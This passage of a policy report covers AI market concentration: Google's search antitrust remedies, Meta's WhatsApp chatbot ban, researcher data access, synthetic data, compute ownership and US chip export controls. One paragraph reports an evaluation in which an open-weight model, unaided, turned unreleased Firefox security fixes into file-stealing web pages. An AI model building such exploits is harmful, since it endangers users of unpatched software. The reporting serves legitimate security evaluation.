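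In the American case, the government asked the court to give publishers more choice over how Google uses their pages. The judge refused because the request was unrelated to the conduct he had found unlawful. The European Commission began investigating Google's use of publishers' pages in December 2025. A month later, Britain's competition authority proposed that Google let publishers opt out of AI summaries without disappearing from search.

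### The search case against Google

The US Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly by paying phone makers, mobile networks and browser developers billions of dollars to make it the exclusive default search engine. According to The Star's *Google illegally maintains monopoly over Internet search, US judge rules* (2024), he put Google's share of general search at 89.2%, and at 94.9% on mobile devices. The first share alone contributes nearly 8,000 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration.

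The default agreements also brought Google data. People type about nine times as many searches into Google as into all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. One of Google's main ranking systems, Navboost, learns from 13 months of searches and clicks, and Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as many. The advantage is greatest for rare searches, as the theory of data feedback predicts. Mehta found that better results on these searches helped make Google the only realistic choice as a default, which in turn brought it more searches.

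The market had changed by the time Judge Mehta decided on remedies. No witness at the first trial had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing put them at the centre of the case. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued that September, Mehta admitted that he had no expertise in search engines or AI engineering and that the law required him "to gaze into a crystal ball". He faced Collingridge's dilemma, because search had become hard to change by the time the evidence was complete, while AI assistants were still too new for anyone to know what rules they needed.

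Mehta ordered Google to share two kinds of data with "qualified competitors". They receive certain information about Google's index of web pages once, to help them start building their own. They also receive records of users' searches and clicks at least twice, up to a limit he would set later. Google does not have to share its ranking models, its advertising data or the data it uses to train Gemini. He found no proof that Google's search data made Gemini's answers better than those of its competitors.

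A later *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) from the same court, issued with the final judgment in December, settled who qualifies. A competitor must meet security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to American national security and show that it plans to compete in search. It must prove this again every year, because Mehta feared that some companies would take the data and abandon their plans to compete. Developers of AI assistants can also qualify, and he named OpenAI among the companies that should have no difficulty qualifying.

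### Will the shared data help?

Google's economist argued that sharing would discourage innovation by both Google and its rivals, since Google could not keep the rewards of its improvements and rivals could copy them instead of inventing their own. The government's economist replied that stronger rivals would force Google to keep improving. Mehta took the objection seriously and limited how often Google must share. He also thought competition in AI would keep Google from neglecting search.

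Hunt Allcott and colleagues estimated that Google's data on rare searches would raise the share of Bing users who click on a result from 23.5% to 24.8%, and Bing's market share by only about one percentage point. Mehta pointed out that they had studied desktop computers, where Bing is already about as good as Google, and that Bing has more to gain on phones, where it receives 1.3% of searches. The founder of DuckDuckGo, a much smaller search engine, testified that the data would save his company years of work. One of Google's newer ranking models gives better results than earlier models with a hundredth of the training data, so large search records may already be losing value.

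Privacy may limit the remedy more than any of this. People type names, illnesses and addresses into search engines, so Google has to alter the data before releasing it. One method removes every search that too few people have made, including many of the rare searches that small search engines lack. When Google shared search data in Europe under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, Google's privacy filters removed 99% of queries. Mehta set up a technical committee to advise on such questions, and the limit on data releases will depend partly on how useful the filtered data is.

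The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, warned that scaling back the government's proposals could make them ineffective, and noted that Google's search index appears to be at least ten times the size of its nearest rival's. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) argues that the remedies are too weak for the offence. His employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs supporting the government. He wrote the article the day after a judge in a second case, over Google's advertising tools, also refused to break up the company.

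Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's argument that competition on the merits never breaks antitrust law. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides have jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. They are also still arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the remedies. As of early October 2026, almost six years after the government sued, the appeals court had not ruled on whether Google broke the law.

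### Assistants and the apps people already use

Even an excellent new AI assistant may find few users if phones come with another one installed. In January 2025, a few months after losing the search case, Google began paying Samsung to install Gemini on Samsung phones. Mehta's judgment is meant to prevent a repeat of what happened in search. Google may no longer sign exclusive contracts for Gemini or the older Google Assistant, refuse its app store to phone makers that won't install them, or make payments conditional on keeping them installed for more than a year. It must also let its partners offer rival assistants.

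But Google can still pay for the default position. Mehta feared that a ban would badly hurt the browser developers and phone makers that depend partly on these payments. He also hoped that well-funded AI companies could now bid against Google, and said he would reconsider if competition did not recover. In Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, state officials object that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Their objection is strongest for small developers, because a company with a better assistant but little money cannot outbid Google for a place on a phone, even if OpenAI may be able to.

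The owner of a messaging app can block chatbot providers' access to users more directly. In October 2025 Meta announced new terms for businesses on WhatsApp that barred general-purpose chatbots from January 2026, leaving its own assistant as the only one on the app. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls such decisions private governance, because a contract written by one company works like a public rule for those who depend on it. He thinks the danger is greatest when the service is important, its provider is hard to replace, and the provider's decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them.

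In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend WhatsApp's terms for rival AI chatbots while it investigated. Meta then offered rivals access across the EU for a fee, which the European Commission considered too high for them to survive. On 9 June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore the earlier access until the Commission's investigation ends or until June 2029, with fines of up to 10% of annual revenue if it does not comply (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta said it would appeal, and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a service that ordinary European businesses pay for.

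Meta had also argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that chatbots strained its systems. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected both arguments and concluded that waiting risked irreparable harm to the market. It acted about five months after the ban took effect, while the search case took almost four years to produce a finding. An interim order is easier to correct than a final judgment, but the Commission could impose it so quickly only by acting before proving that Meta broke the law.

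### What researchers can see of platforms

Competitors want platform data to build products, while outside researchers want it to study how a platform affects its users, for example whether its recommendations spread false medical advice. For about a decade, much of this research relied on free interfaces that let programs request public posts.

Companies began closing these interfaces at about the time AI developers started looking for text. Twitter, now X, ended free access in early 2023 and charged from about $42,000 a month for large-scale access. Reddit introduced charges that summer. In August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers had used to track how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, accepts academics and non-profit researchers but excludes most journalists. AI developers could sign licences worth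 millions but university groups could not, so the restrictions shut out many independent critics as well as the free users the companies had wanted to charge.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated. It creates two rights of access:

- Qualifying researchers can study publicly accessible data, such as posts and the number of views they receive, without going through a regulator.
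- Vetted researchers can request internal data, such as records of what a recommendation system showed to users. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and study risks to society that the law covers.

Researchers who want internal data apply to a national regulator, which decides whether to order the platform to provide it. Ireland's regulator handles much of this work because many of the largest platforms have their European headquarters in Dublin. A platform has 15 days to ask for changes if it does not have the data or if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must propose another way of answering the question. The regulator makes the final decision, but it may have to rely on the platform's description of what data exists.

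Researchers have been slow to gain access under the law. It was fully in force from February 2024, but they could not apply for internal data until 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Public data was also hard to get. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had put researchers through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms forbade eligible researchers to collect public data themselves. The fine confirmed that researchers had a right to this data, which X had by then refused them for more than two years.

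Article 40 covers designated services, not AI models as such. A researcher could use it to study how an assistant's posts spread on a social network, but not to obtain users' private chats with an assistant just because the underlying model is powerful. As people move from public posts to private chats with an assistant, outsiders will be able to examine less of what they see.

### Can machine-made data replace users?

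Developers may no longer need so much data from people, which is one reason to worry less about unequal control over it. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University spent less than $500 to have an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, which they used to train a model called Alpaca. In a small comparison, Alpaca followed instructions about as well as the OpenAI model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that had learned much of its reasoning from mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and neither group needed a search engine or a social network to obtain this data.

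These cases weaken the claim that newcomers cannot catch up without millions of users. But they also relied on models that another company, or the same one, had already trained at much greater expense. The Stanford group started from a Meta model and imitated an OpenAI one, and OpenAI's terms would have barred a company from selling the result as a competitor. DeepSeek's method works best where a program can check whether an answer is right. No program can check in the same way whether a user wanted a shorter answer, or which of two shops is still open.

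Machine-made data can also lose detail. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier ones and found that rare cases disappeared first. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed the same year that developers can avoid this deterioration by adding machine-made text to the original human text instead of replacing it. Developers therefore still need some human data, especially unusual examples, which small companies find hardest to collect.

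Incumbents' advantage in training data is probably smaller than their share of users suggests, particularly for subjects with checkable answers. Their control of default settings and messaging apps is harder to overcome, because a developer cannot generate users the way it can generate data. Researchers also cannot use synthetic records to find out what a platform actually showed its users. Generating training data takes compute, since a model may have to attempt a problem many times before it produces an answer worth learning from. A developer without users can make up for some of the missing data, but only if it can get enough chips.

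## Who owns and who uses AI compute, 2022 to 2026

A developer needs chips to generate its own training data, and a few American companies own most AI chips. These companies use some of the chips themselves and rent out many of the rest, sometimes to competing AI developers, so the largest owners of compute are not always its largest users.

### The five largest owners

Technology companies seldom publish how many AI chips they own, so Epoch AI uses suppliers' reported revenue and typical chip prices to estimate how many chips each supplier has sold. It then divides those chips among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts think Microsoft accounts for about a fifth. Because many of these inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI repeats the calculation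 many times with different plausible values and reports the median result with a range.

By this method, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of these come from TPUs, which Google designs, while the other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia chips. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute.

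These figures allow a rough estimate of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Google's 25% contributes 625 points. Meta held about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, or 11.5%. If Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle split the rest of the five companies' 71% evenly, each also had 11.5%, and the five together would contribute about 1,150 points. The many smaller owners would add little. By this estimate, ownership was moderately concentrated under the American thresholds.

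Epoch AI's estimates include some chips that were still waiting to be installed and leave out chips smuggled into China. They compare chips by top speed, although Epoch AI warns that memory and software can make two chips of equal speed perform very differently. The figures also go out of date quickly, because the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If it roughly tripled again in 2026, about two-thirds of the compute now in existence is newer than the ownership estimate.

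### The largest users

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving users. The last column divides each estimate by 16 million H100-equivalents, a reasonable figure for the compute then running worldwide.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
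| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

Estimates of the five developers' share of AI compute depend on how long chips take to install. By the end of 2025, suppliers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s. If installation takes three months, the equivalent of about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38% of that capacity. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, and the five used 51%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five probably used less than half, and OpenAI between 10% and 15%.

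The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are the least certain because their parent companies do not publish how they divide their chips. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. Meta uses a large part of its compute to choose which posts and advertisements to show people. Smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and makers of image, video and biology software use much of the remaining compute.

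In 2025, compute use was less concentrated than compute ownership. Based on the 16 million figure, the five developers would contribute about 325 points to a concentration index for use, compared with about 1,150 points for the five owners in a concentration index for ownership.

The difference may not last. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's illustration supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with a joint share of 20%, and that their compute keeps quadrupling every year while the total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

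share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

This gives a share of 27% after one year, 41% after two and a half, and 84% after five. The share would pass 100% in the sixth year, so before then the two companies would have to slow down or the world would have to build chips faster.

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects a somewhat faster change. In August 2026, on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, he said that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking about a third of the new compute coming online that year and would take 40–50% the next. His figures include the machines Amazon uses to run Anthropic's models for its own customers. Spending data are consistent with this. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure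 in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Patel attributes this to the two companies' ability to outbid everyone else. A megawatt of computing capacity costs about $10–15 million a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. But he thinks the two would have to push prices up to perhaps $25–50 million a megawatt to obtain 70% of the world's compute, and that Google, Meta or Amazon might refuse to sell that much. He also thinks their revenue would grow more slowly if safety concerns or regulation kept their best models off the market.

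### Renting from a competitor

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, so they depend on the cloud companies that own it. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in exchange for equity, rights to part of the developers' revenue, and various rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services.

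FTC staff warned that such agreements could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and for other developers to obtain chips and engineers. The cloud companies could also learn confidential details of the developers' technology and finances. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all build their own AI models, so this information could help them compete with the developers. The report did not find that anyone had broken the law.

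Since then both developers have added suppliers. In 2026 Anthropic expanded its agreements with Amazon and Google, signed one with the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, and agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis owned by xAI, SpaceX's AI business. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Anthropic will also rent part of the newer Colossus 2 and pay up to $15 billion a year for both.

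SpaceX has strengthened a competitor because, according to Patel, companies whose models earn less can make more money by renting out their machines than by using them. This supports Barnett's argument that a host will rarely cut off a customer who pays well. But if SpaceX's models began to earn as much per megawatt as Anthropic's, SpaceX would have a reason to take the machines back when the contract ended, or to charge Anthropic far more for them. Having several suppliers protects Anthropic better than SpaceX's goodwill does, but replacing a quarter of a million chips takes time when chips are scarce.

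Switching suppliers may also require engineering work. Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x*, another interview with Patel, gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which designed its model around a generation of Nvidia chips. The model runs poorly on Google's TPUs.

A developer can also earn money from machines it does not control. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers and shares the revenue with OpenAI. Counting these machines would raise OpenAI's compute by perhaps a quarter, but Epoch AI notes that OpenAI has no operational control over them. If OpenAI found a dangerous fault in a model, it would presumably need Microsoft's help to withdraw the model from those customers.

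### Competition cases over the cloud

Competition authorities have examined cloud services more closely than AI chips. In July 2025 an inquiry group at Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British spending on rented computing infrastructure. Together these shares add 1,800 to 3,200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. The obstacles included fees for moving data out and technical differences between clouds, and Microsoft's licences made its software more expensive to run on competitors' machines. The group did not impose remedies itself but recommended that the authority consider using its newer powers to set rules for individual companies.

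In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, although neither met the act's usual size thresholds. The Commission hoped to finish in about a year. From January 2027, a separate EU law, the Data Act, bans charges for switching cloud providers. The ban should help an ordinary business that stores its records with Amazon more than a developer with a million chips to replace, because few other companies have that many to rent.

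Sequoia Capital says Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is financing smaller cloud companies, known as neoclouds, to keep a few giants from dominating the market. This gives developers more companies to rent computing power from, but the neoclouds depend on Nvidia for both chips and money.

### Nvidia, TSMC and ASML

The companies that supply AI compute are much more concentrated than those that own it. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips but does not manufacture them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC prints the finest patterns on a chip with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The table combines the estimate of Google's compute with 2025 market shares from *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing by WireScreen, a company that sells business data.

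| Resource | Largest holder | Share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute | Google | about 25% | 625 |
| Graphics processors sold separately (discrete GPUs) | Nvidia | about 92% | 8,464 |
| Manufacture of the most advanced AI chips | TSMC | about 90% | 8,100 |
| EUV machines | ASML | 100% | 10,000 |

Nvidia's share of AI compute is lower than its share of graphics processors, because Google's TPUs, which are not graphics processors, make up about a fifth of the world's AI compute. TSMC manufactures both companies' chips, so a company that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's still relies on TSMC.

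ASML cannot quickly supply many more machines, because its own suppliers are slow to expand. Patel said that the German optics company Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for EUV machines, had only recently accepted that it would need to make enough for 100 machines a year by 2030. His interviewer calculated that about $6 billion of investment in chip factories adds a gigawatt of new chips every year, and that these earn AI companies many times as much. With so much money at stake, he doubted that a shortage of mirrors could last. Patel replied that demand takes years to reach suppliers down the chain, and that AI developers cannot yet pay for the whole expansion from their own revenue. Both could be right, since suppliers may eventually expand but take years to do so.

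The EUV business has most of the features Collingridge used to identify inflexible technologies, including long lead times, heavy investment and dependence on specialised equipment. A government that wanted a second source of EUV machines would have to plan many years ahead.

### Compute by country

Most AI chips are in the United States. Epoch AI estimated from customs records and data on Chinese production that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went there, and about 10% to China. An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found similar shares of 75% and 15%, but its data covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such figures for China as lower bounds because information about Chinese computing is scarce.

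Control over AI chips depends on who runs the data centre and who designed the chips, as well as on where they are. In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu asked which country each data centre is in, which country's company runs it, and which country's company designed its chips. They found that only just over thirty countries had data centres offering AI chips for rent, and American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of these facilities. A government can inspect or close a data centre on its own territory. But if an American company runs the centre on Nvidia chips, the US government can put pressure on the company and restrict the supply of new chips through export controls.

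China has its own cloud companies and chip designers but far less computing capacity. One of its largest AI data centres is Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its size from satellite images and public documents. The visible cooling equipment indicates how much power the buildings can use, and the efficiency of Huawei's chips indicates how much computing that power allows. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the campus's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and projects 141,000 by early 2028.

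China has plenty of electricity, so its main shortage is chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia produces about 25 times as much total compute as Huawei, which makes fewer and less powerful chips. The tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period.

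Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Chinese companies owned about 1 million at the end of 2025, so renting may roughly double the compute they can use. Renting is less secure than owning chips. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), the American government and AI companies moved in November 2026 to block these rentals, along with chip smuggling.

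Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand in China. Countries without their own chip industry may therefore find it harder to buy from China instead of the United States.

### Falling prices and public computers

Several developments work against concentration, and falling prices may be the most powerful. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions fell much faster than average. In less than 18 months from January 2025, it dropped 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. A hospital or a small company can therefore soon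 afford AI capabilities that only the richest users could buy a year or two earlier.

Lower prices have not made chips easier to obtain. The hourly cost of renting one rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. The likely reason, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), is that the number of tokens the world's chips can process is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand appears to be growing about tenfold. Efficiency gains help anyone who wants last year's capability, but a company that wants to train the next leading model still has to compete for chips.

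Cheaper models may also leave the owners of compute as powerful as before. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026), by a Mozilla fellow, describes four possible AI markets, which differ in how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build one. Where models are cheap and interchangeable, the leading developers lose much of their advantage and companies that build applications gain. Suppliers of chips and compute do well in all four markets. Gahntz recommends making it easier to switch between clouds and using public purchasing to support alternatives.

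A collapse in AI investment might not spread control either. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the five largest owners were on course, by the third quarter of 2026, to be spending more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant companies could absorb weakened rivals after a crash unless regulators act first.

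Governments have built public computers for researchers who cannot afford to rent from these companies. Britain's largest, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. OpenAI had about 320 times as much compute at the end of that year. At the speeds used earlier for GPT-3, Isambard-AI could repeat that model's training run in about 40 hours, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy the machine for almost a year and a half. The British government plans to expand its public AI computing about twentyfold by 2030. Twenty machines like Isambard-AI would have about 109,000 H100-equivalents, or 6% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

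A public computer of this size cannot match a frontier developer's compute, but independent critics can still use it to test existing models, which takes far less compute than training them. With Isambard-AI, university researchers can run and modify large open-weight models without a cloud company's permission. They still need a developer to publish a model worth studying, and Britain still has to buy the chips from Nvidia.

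### Zuckerberg's manifesto and Goodman's reply

In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a manifesto arguing that companies should distribute superintelligence widely and "give every person the ability to direct it". He favoured open-weight models and thought the main danger to freedom was governments becoming too powerful for individuals to resist. He accepted that compute will always be limited, but said technology companies should build much more of it and devote most of it to people's individual goals.

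In *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, Goodman (2026) replied that this leaves the companies to decide who gets compute and for what. Everyone's personal AI agent would run on machines belonging to a few owners, including Meta, and users would have only the owners' word that the machines would remain available. Goodman cited the finding that hyperscalers own more than 70% of AI compute, but named only Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as the owners. The figure also includes Meta, and the other four hold about 60%. The error makes little difference to Goodman's argument because Meta is also a very large owner.

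Zuckerberg and Goodman were partly discussing different kinds of control. Zuckerberg was concerned with who gives AI systems their tasks, and Goodman with who can withdraw the hardware they run on. Under Barnett's distinction, both can be right about the present, because many people can direct AI while few own the hardware. Goodman's argument is stronger for cases where the interests of owners and users conflict, since the manifesto gives users no way to enforce its promises.

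Goodman proposed applying old rules for telephone networks and other utilities to cloud companies. Cloud companies would have to serve all customers on fair terms, as common carriers do, and might also have to connect with one another's systems. Such rules would have helped Bunker Ramo in the 1960s, when AT&T and Western Union refused to lease it lines. They are harder to apply when chips are scarce. If cloud companies had to sell to the highest bidder, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably obtain even more of the world's compute. A regulator that wanted a different result would have to reserve some capacity for smaller users and decide which of them deserved it.

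### Open-weight models

Open-weight models spread control more widely than any access rule, because anyone with suitable hardware can run and change them. A benefits office using such a model could keep the version it had tested, even after the developer released a worse one. It could also pay another company to retrain the model. Patel described how easily a new business can rent Nvidia hardware, download the parameters of the Chinese model Kimi, and sell access to it at a profit.

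Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months on its index of capabilities, slightly more than in October 2025. The average difference was eight points, comparable to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A four-month delay matters little to most organisations, but they will have this alternative to closed models only as long as some developer with enough chips to train a strong model chooses to publish the weights.

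Once people have downloaded the files that make up an open-weight model, nobody can take them back. The developer cannot see who is using the copies or correct a fault in them. It can remove the files from its own website, but other people will already have shared them. It can publish a safer version, but cannot make anyone install it. Users can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. By contrast, a developer that offers a model only through its own service can change or withdraw it for every customer at once.

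Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an Epoch AI experiment in which researchers asked GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to study security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. Without human help, the model worked out which weaknesses the fixes addressed and built web pages that could steal files from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, but the researchers could not repeat the result with Google's Chrome. GLM's developer cannot remove this ability from copies that people already have. The practical remedy is for browser makers to deliver their fixes faster, which leaves the work to people who had no part in the decision to release the model.

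In Collingridge's terms, publishing a model's parameters is a decision with a very high control cost, even if people quickly discover it was a mistake. A developer can postpone publication by first offering the model only through its own service and watching how people use it. After publication, the shortage of compute still limits some kinds of misuse. Someone who wants to run thousands of copies of a large model will usually have to rent chips, and a cloud company can refuse to provide them. But it cannot stop someone who already owns enough hardware to run a single copy.

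## Compute as a point of regulation, 2022 to 2026

A cloud company can refuse to rent chips to a customer, and a government can order it to refuse. Since 2022 the United States, the European Union and California have used compute to decide who may obtain AI chips or which developers must meet extra requirements. Supporters argue that concentration helps oversight, because a regulator can monitor a few chip suppliers and some very large data centres more easily than everyone who might write a program.

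### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues rest this argument on four properties of compute, each of which makes particular policies possible.

Large amounts of compute are detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, usually in one place, along with the power lines and cooling equipment they need. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres in the world were in the largest class in 2023. Satellite images reveal most such buildings, so governments can work out which companies and countries could train a leading model. However, the images do not show what the machines are doing, and many large data centres do work unrelated to AI.

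Compute is also excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it. This makes export controls possible and lets a cloud company cut off a customer. Ideas are harder to withhold. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

Compute can be measured, so a law can tie duties to a specific amount of it. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, and cloud companies already record each customer's chip-hours for billing.

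An international register of chips would be practical because the supply chain is so concentrated. TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips and could give each one an identifier, and sellers could report every later transfer. Anyone who wanted untraced chips would need to build a secret factory, which would be extremely difficult.

Sastry and colleagues want governments to monitor the training of models as well as their use. Thieves can steal a finished model even if its developer never published it, and a single copy runs on little hardware. Training a large model, by contrast, takes so many chips that it is hard to hide. The argument does not cover small specialised models, some of which could be dangerous, for example in biology, despite using little compute.

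### Export controls on chips

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that were very fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. A year later BIS dropped the connection-speed limit and set its limits by processing power, which stopped those sales, and Nvidia designed the less powerful H20. Because each limit was an exact number, Nvidia could design a chip just under it.

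In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally withdraw it until November 2026. In between, companies could not be sure which parts of the older guidance still applied. As one result, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence for up to 18 months before BIS confirmed in May 2026 that such sales need one. American officials disagreed about whether this gap in the rules had ever existed.

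Chinese companies could also rent access to chips they could not buy. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling such access. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

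"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For an Nvidia H100, it comes to about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At the speed used earlier for GPT-3, 760 H100s could repeat that model's training run in 12 days but would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. The limit is therefore low enough to cover renters far smaller than a frontier developer. It applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one, so a customer who only wants to serve users might avoid it by renting a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites. Training a large model requires chips that exchange data quickly.

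The rule also shows a limit of excludability. Once an exported chip is running in Malaysia, the American government depends on the data centre to find out who is using the chip and report this truthfully.

### Asking cloud companies to identify their customers

Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check who their customers are, as banks must, and report very large uses of compute to the regulator. This would give the regulator information that satellites cannot. If a dangerous model were discovered, the regulator would also know whom to ask to shut it down.

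President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to introduce checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. The department's draft rule, published in January 2024, would have required the companies to verify these customers' identities and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when Biden left office a year later.

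The November 2026 rule partly serves the same purpose, since data centres and their suppliers now need to know who owns their customers. But the rule concerns the nationality of the customer's parent company, so a reckless developer from a friendly country can rent as many chips as it can pay for without triggering any check.

### What the thresholds trigger

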